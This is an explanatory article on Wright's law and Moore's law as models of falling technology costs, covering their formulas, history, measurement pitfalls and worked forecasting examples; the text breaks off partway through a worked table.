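# Wright's law and Moore's law as models of falling technology costs

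## What do the two laws say about falling costs?

Wright's law and Moore's law are statistical models of how the cost of a technology falls. Under Wright's law, the cost of making one unit of a product drops by a fixed percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles. Under Moore's law, in the general form that forecasters now use, the cost drops by a fixed percentage every year. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, published his finding in 1936, based on aircraft data. Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, whose original observation concerned only the number of transistors on a chip.

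Forecasters have since applied both models beyond aircraft and chips, to solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer. Governments use them to judge how much support a new energy technology needs before it can compete. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses Wright's formula in its method for estimating the cost of fusion plants.

The two formulas are short:

Wright's law: c = A x^(-b)

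Moore's law: c = c0 e^(-mt)

In both laws, c is the unit cost. In Wright's law, x is cumulative production, the total number of units made up to a given date, and A is the cost when x equals one. The Wright exponent, b, is a positive number that sets how steeply cost falls as production accumulates. In Moore's law, t is the number of years since a chosen starting date, c0 is the cost on that date, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The annual rate of decline, m, is the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of cost. When m is small, it is close to the fraction by which cost falls each year. For example, an m of 0.10 means that cost falls by about 9.5% a year.

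People usually quote the learning rate rather than b itself. This is the percentage fall in unit cost for each doubling of cumulative production, and it equals 1 - 2^(-b). Older work tends to use the progress ratio, the share of cost that remains after a doubling. The International Energy Agency's *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (2000) puts the progress ratio of solar modules between 1976 and 1992 at 82%, which is a learning rate of 18%. A low progress ratio therefore means fast improvement, which confuses many first-time readers. The notation also confuses them, because some authors write the exponent as a negative number and nearly everyone uses a different letter for it.

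### Unit cost

Unit cost is usually the total cost of a year's output, or of a batch, divided by the number of units. The unit might be a watt of solar capacity, a kilowatt-hour of electricity or a single transistor. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used inflation-adjusted unit cost as their measure because it can describe many different technologies. They conceded that it is crude, since it leaves out speed, size, looks and everything else a buyer might care about.

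Adjusting for inflation can greatly change how far a cost appears to have fallen. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give the price of a watt of solar capacity as $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, which is a fall by a factor of about 310. But $256 in 1956 was worth about $1,910 in 2013 money, so the real price fell by a factor of about 2,330.

The choice of price index used to adjust for inflation also matters. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010), a study of American coal power since 1882, applied the GDP deflator, which tracks prices across the whole economy, to coal, transport and construction. This preserved the ratios between their prices. An index of an industry's own prices would remove part of the decline that a forecaster wants to measure.

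The unit must also stay comparable from year to year, which is hard to ensure. Farmer and Lafond regard electricity as a favourable case because a kilowatt-hour in 1950 is comparable with one today, although the price now includes the cost of making generation cleaner and safer. By contrast, if a television set improves greatly while its price stays the same, a record of cost per set shows no progress. The cost of the Ford Model T followed Wright's law quite well for as long as Ford made it, but Ford then moved on to better cars that cost more. McNerney and colleagues point out that an extrapolation may hold only while the product has to meet the same performance criteria.

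There may be several sound units for measuring cost, and they can give different learning rates. Danish wind turbines, priced per kilowatt of capacity, had a learning rate of 4% between 1982 and 1997, according to the IEA. Electricity from wind in the European Union, priced per unit of energy, had a learning rate of 18% over nearly the same years. Wind power producers were learning to pick better sites, fit turbines to them and maintain the turbines, none of which is reflected in the price of a turbine.

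### Price is not cost

Firms seldom publish what their products cost to make, so most data sets contain at least some prices instead of costs. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), who studied 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, warn that using prices introduces a bias whenever price and cost change at different rates.

Price and cost can diverge for years. The IEA book describes the usual pattern, drawing on the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy that studied it in the 1960s. A producer launches a new product below cost to create a market. Once its costs have dropped below the price, it keeps the price up to earn a margin, so the price falls slowly, with a progress ratio of 90% or more. Rivals enter, their costs fall too, and eventually the price collapses in a shakeout with a progress ratio of around 60%. That pace cannot last,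 because it would soon push the price below cost. Price and cost have the same learning rate only after the shakeout, when they fall in step.

Between 1976 and 1996, the price of solar modules fell by 16% with each doubling of cumulative production, then by 47% during a short shakeout, then by 21%. Fitting Wright's law to the shakeout alone would have given a learning rate more than twice the one that followed.

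Mature industries also sell below cost. In August 2026, Casey (2026) reported in *Weak demand sends Chinese solar wafer prices below production costs* that Chinese wafers, the thin slices of silicon used to make solar cells, were selling for less than they cost to produce. The same month, Norman (2026) reported in *Daqo New Energy narrows Q2 losses, resumes sales below cost* that Daqo, which makes the purified silicon (polysilicon) used in wafers, had gone back to selling at a loss. Fitting a learning rate to such prices treats the producers' losses as technical progress.

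### Annual and cumulative production

Annual production is what an industry makes in one year. Cumulative production is the running total, which is a rough measure of experience in Wright's law. The table covers a hypothetical product from its first year on the market.

| Year | Units made that year | Cumulative production (x) | Unit cost (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | $100.00 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | $80.00 |
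| 3 | 200 | 400 | $64.00 |
| 4 | 400 | 800 | $51.20 |
| 5 | 800 | 1,600 | $40.96 |

Cumulative production can grow more slowly, but it can never fall. The factory made the same number of units in year 2 as in year 1, which doubled cumulative production. If the factory cut its output to 400 units in year 6, annual production would halve, but cumulative production would still rise to 2,000.

Production records rarely begin with the first unit, and leaving out the early units makes the total too low. Lafond and colleagues estimate the missing units by assuming that production had always grown at its average recorded rate. The missing total then equals the first recorded year's output divided by that growth rate. With 100 units in the first recorded year and growth of 25%, the estimate is 400 earlier units. The correction is much larger for products that grow slowly. Output of neoprene, a synthetic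 rubber, grew by about 1.5% a year in their data, which implies unrecorded output of more than sixty times the first recorded year's output.

Neoprene also shows that a high learning rate need not mean a fast yearly fall in cost. Its exponent in the same data implies a learning rate of about 63%, against 23% for solar modules, yet its cost fell by only about 2% a year and that of solar modules by about 11%. A learning rate measures the fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production. At the recorded pace, a doubling would take some 46 years for neoprene and a little over two for solar modules. The neoprene series covers only 13 years, in which cumulative production grew by about a fifth, so the 63% is an extrapolation.

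Analysts must also choose whose production to count. Between 1990 and 1996, cumulative electricity output from combined-cycle gas plants, which use the waste heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine, tripled worldwide and grew fourteenfold within the European Union. The IEA book reports a learning rate for this electricity of 10% based on world output and 4% based on European output alone. Engineers in one country can learn from plants in another, so analysts should count all the production that engineers learn from, though this is hard to do in practice.

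Cost and production must at least refer to the same product. Wind electricity in the United States had a progress ratio of 68% between 1985 and 1994. Plotting its cost against installed turbine capacity instead of electricity generated gives an absurd apparent progress ratio of 17%.

### Two graphs of the same costs

Both laws are easiest to see on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from $100 to $10 is as long as the step from $10 to $1. A cost that keeps falling by the same percentage therefore drops by the same distance each time.

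Here are the invented costs again, as positions on two graphs. The heights are logarithms to base 10.

| Year | Height on both graphs (log of cost) | Graph 1: distance along a time axis | Graph 2: distance along a logarithmic production axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1 | 2.000 |
| 2 | 1.903 | 2 | 2.301 |
| 3 | 1.806 | 3 | 2.602 |
| 4 | 1.709 | 4 | 2.903 |
| 5 | 1.612 | 5 | 3.204 |

Graph 1 has a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary calendar as its horizontal axis. Each year moves the point one step to the right and 0.097 down, so the points form a straight line, as Moore's law predicts. On graph 2, both axes are logarithmic. Each doubling of cumulative production moves the point 0.301 to the right and 0.097 down, so the points again form a straight line, as Wright's law predicts. Dividing 0.097 by 0.301 gives the product's Wright exponent, 0.322, and the learning rate is 20%.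 The product follows both laws only because its cumulative production doubles every year. In many real industries, cumulative production grows almost as steadily.

A constant percentage fall in price is hard to see on a graph with ordinary axes. On the IEA's fitted curve for solar modules, doubling cumulative sales from 3.125 megawatts cut the price by $4.10 from $22.80 a watt, while doubling them from 100 megawatts cut it by only $1.50 from $8.40. Both are falls of 18%, but on ordinary axes the curve drops steeply and then seems to go flat. The IEA book suggests that this is why some authors believed that learning happens only when a product is new. The later doublings do take far more production, with the one from 100 megawatts requiring another 100, compared with about three for the one from 3.125.

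### A date or a production figure

Moore's law forecasts cost from the date, while Wright's law forecasts it from cumulative production. Moore's law gives a cost of $32.77 for the invented product in year 6, regardless of how many units the factory makes. Wright's law gives the same cost if the factory makes another 1,600 units that year, which doubles cumulative production once more. If demand falls and the factory makes only 400, Wright's law gives about $38.12.

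Nagy and colleagues note that forecasting the cost in a particular year with Wright's law requires the additional step of forecasting production first. That forecast introduces its own errors. Unlike Moore's law, Wright's law can be used to estimate what would happen to cost if an industry built more or less than expected, but the estimate is useful only if production actually brings cost down.

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares one Moore's law model with three versions of Wright's law, which differ in whether countries learn from the world's installations or only from their own, and in whether they all learn at the same rate. The study found that global learning dominates, even for the parts of a project's cost that look most local. If learning were purely local, costs would probably diverge between countries that build at different speeds.

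Wright's law and Moore's law are both examples of what *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) calls trend extrapolation, in which an analyst finds the curve that best fits past data and extends it. They are not laws in the sense that physics has laws. McNerney and colleagues use "experience curve" for the plot of cost against cumulative production, whatever its shape, and "Wright's law" for the hypothesis that the shape is a power law, meaning that cost depends on cumulative production raised to a fixed power.

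Some technologies do not get cheaper. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and set aside 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline, among them crude oil, refined cane sugar and nuclear electricity. Even the full sample probably makes the two laws look more widely applicable than they are, because most of the data come from a database of published experience curves, and people usually publish these curves for products that were getting cheaper.

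## Where did the two laws come from?

Wright wrote about the labour that goes into an aeroplane, and Moore about how many components it made sense to put on one chip. Neither stated the law named after him in the form that forecasters use today. Military buyers, economists and management consultants turned Wright's curve into a general rule about cost. Moore's observation developed separately, and researchers tested the two ideas on the same products only decades later.

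### Wright's aircraft

Wright was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, an American aircraft maker, when he published *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936). According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, he was apparently inspired by mass-produced cars and the dream of a family aeroplane. He had started in 1922 with a curve for labour alone, drawn through two or three points from past production of one model in different quantities. He corrected the curve as more data came in, but Mishina reports that the production sequence included only some number under 150 aircraft in one of his cases and under 40 in the other.

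The horizontal axis of Wright's graphs was N, an aircraft's place in the production sequence. Billon's (1960) doctoral thesis, *Industrial Time Reduction Curves as Tools for Forecasting*, which quotes Wright's article, shows that the vertical axis was the average labour per aircraft over the whole run so far, not the labour in the latest aircraft. Each time the quantity doubled, this average fell to 80% of its previous value. Plotted on two logarithmic axes, this gave a straight line, which Wright called the 80 per cent curve. Its exponent is 0.322.

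Materials got cheaper too, but more slowly. Wright gave raw materials a 95% curve, which is a learning rate of only 5%, and purchased materials a somewhat steeper one, because more labour had gone into making them. As runs grew longer, factories wasted less material, cut it more efficiently and bought it on better terms. Wright put waste at 25 or 30% of material cost in runs of 25 to 50 aircraft and at 20% in a run of 100. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, notes that Wright's curve for total cost changed slope at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 aircraft, and the last two figures lie far beyond anything in Wright's data.

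Wright thought that labour fell because workers became more proficient and a longer run spread the time spent setting up machines over more aircraft. A longer run also justified better tooling, which, along with standard procedures, allowed a factory to employ less skilled people. Mishina points out how closely this follows Adam Smith, who in 1776 explained the output of a pin factory by the workers' dexterity, the time they saved by not switching tasks, and machinery.

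The resemblance matters because Smith was explaining the advantages of operating at a large scale, not of long experience. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, finds that only one of Wright's explanations is unambiguously about an organisation learning, while the others fit ordinary economies of scale equally well. Thompson also notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Wright may not have cared whether the variable was the total built or the rate of building. Mishina says that factories took so long to build each aircraft, and sold so few, that a monthly rate would have been hard to measure. This is partly why Wright plotted cost against cumulative production.

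Wright may not have been the first to discover the law that bears his name. Billon cites two writers who credit the 80% relationship to Leslie McDill, commander of the Army's McCook Field in Ohio in 1925, though one of them dates the work to about 1932. McDill published nothing on it, so nobody can settle the matter. Thompson finds, however, that the idea that organisations learn played a part in military procurement at least a decade before Wright's paper.

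### The curve as a procurement tool

The word "learning" came from psychology. In the 1890s the psychologist William Bryan measured how telegraph operators improved with practice, and aircraft manufacturers later borrowed the term for their own curve. By 1956, when *Learning Curve Theory as Applied to Production Costs* was published for automotive and aircraft engineers, "learning curve" was the popular name. Billon considered it a misnomer. A single worker's speed usually levels off after some weeks, but labour per unit could keep falling after a factory had made thousands of units, which suggested that managers and engineers were responsible for much of the later improvement.

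The Second World War made the curve standard practice. The Army Air Forces required manufacturers to report production data, and by the end of the war hundreds of aircraft plants were using the curve for planning. Wright ran American aircraft production during the war and reputedly forecast costs with his own law, according to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer's *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020). After the war, the Air Force and its contractors used the curve to negotiate prices, and contractors also used it to estimate the floor space, tooling and working capital they would need.

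This made the data harder to interpret, because if a buyer and a seller both expect labour to fall by 20% with each doubling and agree a price on that basis, labour may fall because the factory is working to the plan. Billon tested this by collecting labour records for 54 products from three manufacturers that did not plan with the curve. In 50 cases the correlation with a straight line on logarithmic axes was above 0.90, so the pattern did not depend on planning for it. But the slopes varied a good deal, even among models of one product made by the same firm. Billon concluded that a manufacturer could not forecast labour well until it had built some units of the new product.

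Meanwhile, the curve had gained a second definition. The Air Force commissioned J. R. Crawford to check Wright's theory against wartime production, and in 1947 he found that the labour in each individual aircraft, rather than the average over the run, fell by a constant percentage per doubling (Ahern and Ritschel, 2025). The two definitions use the same form of equation but give different answers. Suppose the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours and the curve is 80%, meaning a 20% fall per doubling. The second aircraft takes 60,000 hours on Wright's definition, because the two have to average 80,000, and 80,000 hours on Crawford's. For a run of 100 aircraft, the totals are about 2.3 million hours on Wright's definition and 3.3 million on Crawford's, so an estimator who applies a slope from one definition to the other can be out by more than 40%. Wright's law in its modern form gives the cost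 of a unit, so it is closer to Crawford's definition.

After the war the Air Force paid for further studies, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the military. Armen Alchian, a RAND economist, tested how accurately fitted curves predicted labour. In *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, Asher (1956), also a RAND economist, questioned whether the straight line was an accurate description.

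Asher's argument, which Colasuonno summarises, is that if the cost curve for each part of an aircraft is straight on logarithmic axes, the curve for the total can be straight only if all the parts have the same slope. For example, an aircraft's cost might at first be half labour, on Wright's 80% curve, and half raw material, on his 95% curve. The first doubling of production cuts the total by 12.5%. By the eleventh doubling, raw material accounts for about 85% of the cost, and the total falls by only about 7%. The total curve flattens even though the cost of each part is still falling by the same percentage with each doubling.

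### Arrow makes production a cause

Economists came to the curve while trying to explain economic growth. In the 1950s Robert Solow and others had shown that the accumulation of machinery explained only part of the growth in incomes. They attributed the rest to technological progress, which their models treated as a function of time. Arrow (1962), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, found this unsatisfying. He wrote that trend projections are "basically a confession of ignorance" and, worse in practice, "are not policy variables". Governments can influence how much an industry builds, unlike the passage of time.

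Wright's work on aircraft gave Arrow a variable to use in place of the date. Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow's “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics* that Arrow was struck by the finding that the labour needed for the Nth airframe falls as N^(-1/3). This is the 80% curve with the exponent rounded up slightly, and RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* uses "Minus One-third Curve" as another name for it. The finding is credited to Wright, but measuring the labour for the Nth airframe follows Crawford's definition. Arrow also took from psychology the conclusion that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a curve on which labour per airframe falls by the same percentage each time the number of identical aircraft built doubles.

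A manufacturer could use Wright's curve to estimate what a bigger order would cost. In Arrow's theory, production became a source of technological progress for a whole economy, so building more today could make everyone more productive later. Solow (1997), in *Learning from ‘Learning by Doing’*, added innovation as a second source. In his version, the labour needed per unit declines fairly smoothly at a pace tied to investment in new equipment, and also drops suddenly whenever an innovation arrives.

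Thompson calls the close relationship between cost and cumulative production one of the best documented in economics. But he objects to inferring organisational learning from it, because he thinks researchers have produced too little direct evidence for that inference.

### The Boston Consulting Group extends it to all costs

*Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) introduced business readers to the aircraft curve and calls the learning curve universal. In 1966 the Boston Consulting Group used the name "experience curve" for a curve that covered the whole cost of a product. At least one aircraft maker had already used that name for the older curve, which covered direct labour. In *The Experience Curve*, Bruce Henderson, the group's founder, wrote that direct labour fell by 10 to 15% per doubling.

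Henderson recalls that one client, in a process industry, had successfully cut its costs for years but was still only a marginal competitor. The consultants guessed that its larger rivals had moved further down the same curve. They next looked at a maker of television components, whose costs were falling at very different rates for colour and black-and-white parts, although the same workers made both in the same factory. A curve based on accumulated output could plausibly explain the difference. The main evidence then came from semiconductors, for which the consultants plotted prices from the Electronic Industries Association against the whole industry's accumulated volume. Some prices, after inflation, fell by about 25% with every doubling of that volume. Others stayed level in current dollars for long periods and then began to fall steeply.

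By 1968 Henderson was claiming much more. In a passage that Thompson quotes, he said that all costs decline "consistently around 20—30%" per doubling, "without limit". If cost depends on accumulated output, the firm that sells most gains experience fastest and should end up with the lowest costs, so firms have reason to compete for market share. Henderson even said that the absence of the effect was almost a warning of mismanagement.

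The evidence was weaker than the claim. Baudin (2011), in *Learning or experience curves*, objects that Henderson's 1972 book, *Perspectives on Experience*, relies on prices rather than costs. Henderson also used formerly confidential data from General Electric, Westinghouse and Allis-Chalmers, which antitrust litigation had made public, and plotted them against each firm's own output. But the semiconductor evidence related prices to the output of an entire industry, while the advice concerned one firm's costs and its own experience. An industry's costs can fall because firms copy each other, and then the largest firm gains much less of an advantage.

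Henderson also held that the effect appears in "any cost element, anywhere". Asher's arithmetic still implies that total cost follows a straight line only if every element falls at the same rate, but Wright had already found different rates for labour and materials. Henderson conceded that nobody had adequately explained the mechanism, and added that the same was true of gravitation.

### Moore's chips

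The year before the consultants plotted semiconductor prices against output, the magazine *Electronics* published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), a forecast for the same industry based on time rather than output. The magazine had asked Moore, who was then directing research at Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he started from a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964.

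Moore plotted the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest. Adding components to a very simple chip lowers the cost of each, because the package and the piece of silicon cost about the same whether they hold five components or ten. But a crowded chip is more likely to have a fault, and beyond some point the manufacturer throws away so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cheapest number was about 50, and Moore estimated that it had been doubling roughly every year. He saw no reason why that should stop for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components on a chip by 1975.

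Moore made only one forecast of cost in the article. From a separate graph, he estimated that by 1970 the cheapest chips would hold about 1,000 components, and that each component would cost a tenth as much to make as in 1965. A tenfold fall in five years is about 37% a year, or an m of 0.46. This forecast is the closest the 1965 article comes to the generalised Moore's law, but it covers only one industry.

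Moore's 1965 article did not plot anything against cumulative production, as learning-curve research does. He mentioned volume mainly in the condition that factories could make the larger circuits "in moderate quantities" and in a remark about spreading engineering costs over several identical items. He wrote that getting more working chips from each wafer needed engineering effort but no fundamental research. The article was also partly promotional. Thirty years later, in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) said that he had not expected much precision and had only wanted to show that integrated circuits had a future.

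The prediction held up well. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, analyzed what had caused the increase in chip complexity. Complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since the first planar transistor of 1959, the ancestor of the transistors used on chips. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which together make about 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in design, chiefly in packing components into space that earlier chips had left empty.

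Chips had little empty space left, so Moore thought that clever design could contribute at most another factor of four, while the trends in chip size and line width could continue. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade, but the slowdown came at once. In a 1995 talk, he explained that he had predicted a later slowdown because he knew Intel was about to launch some very dense memory chips. Stray radiation from the packaging corrupted the data in those chips, and they never reached the market. Moore added that he should have trusted his own breakdown, since progress after 1975 followed the combined trend in chip size and line width, which implies a doubling about every 21 months.

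Moore changed his forecast before the data showed any slowdown because he knew which factors had produced the trend, rather than simply fitting a line and extending it. Few people who apply the generalised law to other products have a comparable breakdown of the factors behind their trends.

### From component counts to a rival law

Moore's observation got the name "law" from Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, according to an abstract accompanying the 2006 reprint of Moore's *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*. The abstract also describes the law as having become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Billon had investigated the same possibility in aircraft factories. By 1995, Moore remarked, people had come to use "Moore's law" for almost anything in the semiconductor industry that made a straight line on a graph with one logarithmic axis. That included the cost of a transistor, which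 had fallen by a factor of around ten million since 1960.

Learning-curve researchers already had time as a competing explanation, though they had no familiar name for it. Solow's growth models had explained progress by the passage of time before Arrow objected, and Geanakoplos likens that treatment to Moore's law. In 1969 the economist William Fellner considered elapsed time as an alternative to cumulative output. Mishina calls improvement over time "learning by thinking", as opposed to learning by doing, because engineers keep having ideas whether or not the factory is busy. Other researchers similarly distinguished "autonomous" learning from learning induced by production.

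The name came with studies that extended exponential trends to technologies other than chips. In 2006 Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee measured information technology by what it does, such as storing or transmitting information, and found roughly exponential improvement over about a century, across several generations of hardware. William Nordhaus, an economist who works on climate policy, introduced the time trend to the debate about learning. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer credit his 2014 paper with a simple model of how two problems interact: costs may fall for reasons unrelated to production, and lower prices may raise production. An analyst who ignores either problem can wrongly attribute to experience a fall in costs that would have happened over time anyway.

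In 2013, Nagy and colleagues applied both laws to the unit costs of many different technologies and compared the forecasts that each would have produced. By then, Moore's law was no longer stated in terms of component counts, or Wright's in terms of aircraft labour. The comparison was difficult because the two formulas coincide whenever cumulative production grows exponentially, as Devendra Sahal had shown in 1979.

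## How does Wright's law turn a production forecast into a cost forecast?

A forecaster who uses Wright's law needs four numbers: the latest unit cost (c1), the cumulative production to date (x1), a forecast of cumulative production at some later date (x2) and the Wright exponent (b). The law holds at both dates, so c1 = A x1^(-b) and the future cost is c2 = A x2^(-b). Dividing one equation by the other removes A:

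c2 = c1 (x2/x1)^(-b)

The forecaster needs to know how many times larger cumulative production will be, but not what the first unit cost. Suppose a factory has made 10,000 units, the latest cost $50, and the owner expects to make 15,000 more over three years. Cumulative production will grow by a factor of 2.5. If the exponent b in Wright's law is 0.322, then 2.5^(-0.322) is about 0.745, and the forecast cost of the 25,000th unit is about $37.

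### Learning rates and doublings

The same equation gives the learning rate, which is the fractional fall in cost when cumulative production doubles. In that case x2/x1 is 2, so the new cost is 2^(-b) times the old one. That fraction is the progress ratio, and the learning rate is 1 - 2^(-b). Conversely, the exponent b is the natural logarithm of the progress ratio divided by the natural logarithm of 2, without the minus sign. For a 20% learning rate, the progress ratio is 0.8 and b is 0.223/0.693, or 0.322.

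Each further doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by the progress ratio, as *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) shows. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, three doublings leave 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the original cost. The total fall is 49% rather than 60% because each cut applies to an already reduced cost.

Halving the cost takes 1/b doublings of cumulative production, because each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(-b). At a 20% learning rate, that is about 3.1 doublings, which bring cumulative production to about 8.6 times its present level. A tenfold fall in cost takes 3.32/b doublings, or about 10.3 at the same learning rate, which bring cumulative production to nearly 1,300 times its present level.

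| Learning rate | Progress ratio | Exponent (b) | Doublings to halve cost | Growth in cumulative production to halve cost | Growth to cut cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.074 | 13.5 | 11,700 times | 33 trillion times |
| 10% | 90% | 0.152 | 6.6 | 96 times | 3.8 million times |
| 20% | 80% | 0.322 | 3.1 | 8.6 times | 1,300 times |
| 30% | 70% | 0.515 | 1.9 | 3.8 times | 88 times |
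| 40% | 60% | 0.737 | 1.4 | 2.6 times | 23 times |

The table runs from 5% to 40% because most published learning rates lie in that range, according to a review cited in *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018). A modest difference in the learning rate greatly changes the production required. At a 10% learning rate, the makers of a product that has already sold a million units would have to sell almost four trillion to cut its cost tenfold.

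Cumulative production doubles quickly when a product is new. If a factory makes 1,000 units every year, its second year doubles cumulative production, and at a 20% learning rate the cost falls by 20%. The next doubling takes two years, the one after that four, and the next eight. In year 11 the factory adds only a tenth to its running total, so the cost falls by 3%. In year 51 it falls by 0.6%, though the learning rate has not changed. Way and colleagues likewise note that the effect is much harder to see in mature technologies, because so much experience has already built up. For an old product's cost to keep falling at the same yearly pace, its production has to keep growing. If cumulative production grows by 26% a year, it doubles every three years, however old the product is.

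The formula gives an infinite cost at zero production. Some modellers avoid this by holding the cost constant until production passes a chosen threshold and applying Wright's law only after that.

### The latest unit or the average so far

Wright plotted the average cost of all the aircraft built so far, while Crawford plotted the cost of each one. A simple formula links the two. Adding up the cost of every unit up to x gives approximately the area under the unit cost curve, A x^(1-b)/(1-b). Dividing by x gives the average:

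average cost so far = latest unit cost / (1 - b)

With b at 0.322, the average cost of all units produced so far is about 1.47 times the cost of the latest unit. An analyst who mistakes one for the other will be wrong by almost half, even if the learning rate is exactly right.

Because 1 - b is constant, the two curves have the same slope on logarithmic axes and differ only in height. Goldberg and Touw (2003), in *Statistical Methods for Learning Curves and Cost Analysis*, therefore regard Wright's and Crawford's models as equivalent, provided that the costs include no one-off spending at the start and that the analyst treats production as continuous. Analysts get different answers if they switch models but keep the same first-unit cost.

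The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits American federal spending, states in *Choosing between Unit Formulation and Cumulative Average* that the difference between the two methods' results shrinks as the number of units increases. That is true of the gap in hours or dollars per unit, but not of the percentage gap. In the earlier example, where the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the gap is 20,000 hours (25%) at the second aircraft and about 7,300 hours (32%) at the hundredth.

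GAO recommends the cumulative average for factories that start with prototype tooling, unreliable suppliers or an unsettled design, because averaging smooths out the erratic early costs. Goldberg and Touw see the smoothness as a reason for caution. They fitted both kinds of curve to the costs of a tactical missile, which the manufacturer recorded by production lot, or batch. A straight line on logarithmic axes accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the cost of each lot and 99.86% of the variation in the cumulative average. The second figure is higher mainly because successive averages share most of their data. One expensive lot raises the average for the next several lots, so the points are not independent, and the close fit is poor evidence that the next unit's cost will lie on the line. A cumulative average also keeps falling for some time after the cost of new units has stopped falling.

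A smaller problem with lot records is where to plot a lot's average cost. Cost falls fastest over the first units, so the average equals the cost of a unit before the middle of the lot. For a first lot of 20 units and a learning rate of 10%, Goldberg and Touw place the average at about unit 8. Plotting it halfway through the lot puts it too far to the right.

### Which costs and whose production

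The cost of the first units often includes design work and special tools. Goldberg and Touw note that analysts almost never include the first ship of a class in a learning curve, because the shipyard charges the design of the whole class to that ship. Including it would exaggerate how much of the drop in cost between the first and second ships came from learning.

Using prices instead of costs can distort the starting point, c1, as well as the exponent. Every forecast from the equation above is proportional to c1, so if the latest price is 10% below cost because producers are selling at a loss, every forecast will be 10% too low, even if the exponent is correct. A forecaster who started from the price of Chinese solar wafers in August 2026 would have had this problem.

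The choice of region can change the forecast even when it barely changes the fit. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* relates the cost of a solar farm, excluding its modules, first to each country's installed capacity and then to the capacity installed worldwide. The exponents are 0.31 and 0.37, or learning rates of about 19% and 22%, and each version accounts for 79% of the variation. If a country doubles its own capacity while the world's grows by 30%, the national version gives a 19% fall in cost and the global version only 9%. A forecaster has to choose between them, but the data can't easily separate the two because national and global capacity have mostly grown together.

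A new product may also benefit from experience with an older one. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute accounted for this by adding a constant, B, to the number of units built, so the formula becomes c = A (x + B)^(-b). B is the number of units a newcomer would have to build to match what the producer already knows. If B is 4, going from the first unit to the second is like going from 5 to 6, and at a 20% learning rate the cost falls by under 6%. Colasuonno cites two writers who thought the formula was little used. One of them reported that the institute itself had dropped it because B was too hard to estimate for current projects.

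Factories can also lose experience when production stops. GAO's *Production Rate Effects and Breaks in Production* describes a method for estimating this loss. The estimator judges how much the factory has lost in five areas, such as workers' skills and tooling, and takes a weighted average. In GAO's example, a factory stops for six months after 10 units and loses 31% of its learning. On a curve with a 20% learning rate, the first unit after the restart would cost less than the fourth unit but more than the fifth, instead of what the eleventh would have cost without the break.

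### Production before the records begin

In symbols, the correction that Lafond and colleagues use for missing early production is

x0 = q0/g

where x0 is all the output before the first recorded year, q0 is output in that year and g is the yearly growth rate of output as a fraction. If output had always grown at that rate, the year before the records begin had output of q0/(1 + g), the year before that q0/(1 + g)^2, and so on back without end. These ever smaller amounts add up to q0/g. For solar modules, the correction comes to less than a megawatt and hardly matters.

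The correction makes a large difference for milk. Output grew by about 0.8% a year over the 78 years of the series, so the formula puts total output before the series began at about 125 times that of the first recorded year. Including this earlier output reduces the growth in cumulative production over the period from nearly seven doublings to less than one.

Over those years the cost measure, which for milk is a measure of performance, improved by about 2% a year. That improvement took place over nearly seven doublings, so the learning rate was about 20%. With the correction, Lafond and colleagues get an exponent of 2.59, or a learning rate of 83%.

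The corrected version gives the more sensible forecast, even though its 83% learning rate sounds absurd. If output keeps growing at 0.8% a year, it forecasts that costs will fall about 18% over the next ten years, in line with the past. The uncorrected version forecasts a fall of only about 5%, because it treats the dairy industry as if it began when the records did, which implies that learning will slow as the industry ages.

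The exponent is unreliable, though, because it depends on a guess about unrecorded production. Seven of the 51 products have exponents above 1, and in all seven cumulative production grew by less than 6% a year. Goldberg and Touw rule out exponents above 1 because the area under the unit cost curve, measured from zero production, would be infinite. The formula linking the latest unit's cost to the average cost therefore fails for these seven products.

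### Fitting the exponent by hand

A forecaster has to estimate the exponent from past costs, and there are two common ways to do so. One, called fitting levels, is to plot the logarithm of cost against the logarithm of cumulative production and draw the best straight line through the points. The other is to compare each year's change in log cost with that year's change in log cumulative production.

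Here is a short invented series, with the calculations for the second method.

| Year | Cumulative production | Unit cost | Change in log production (X) | Change in log cost (Y) | X × Y | X × X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $100 | | | | |
| 2 | 200 | $82 | 0.693 | -0.198 | -0.1376 | 0.4805 |
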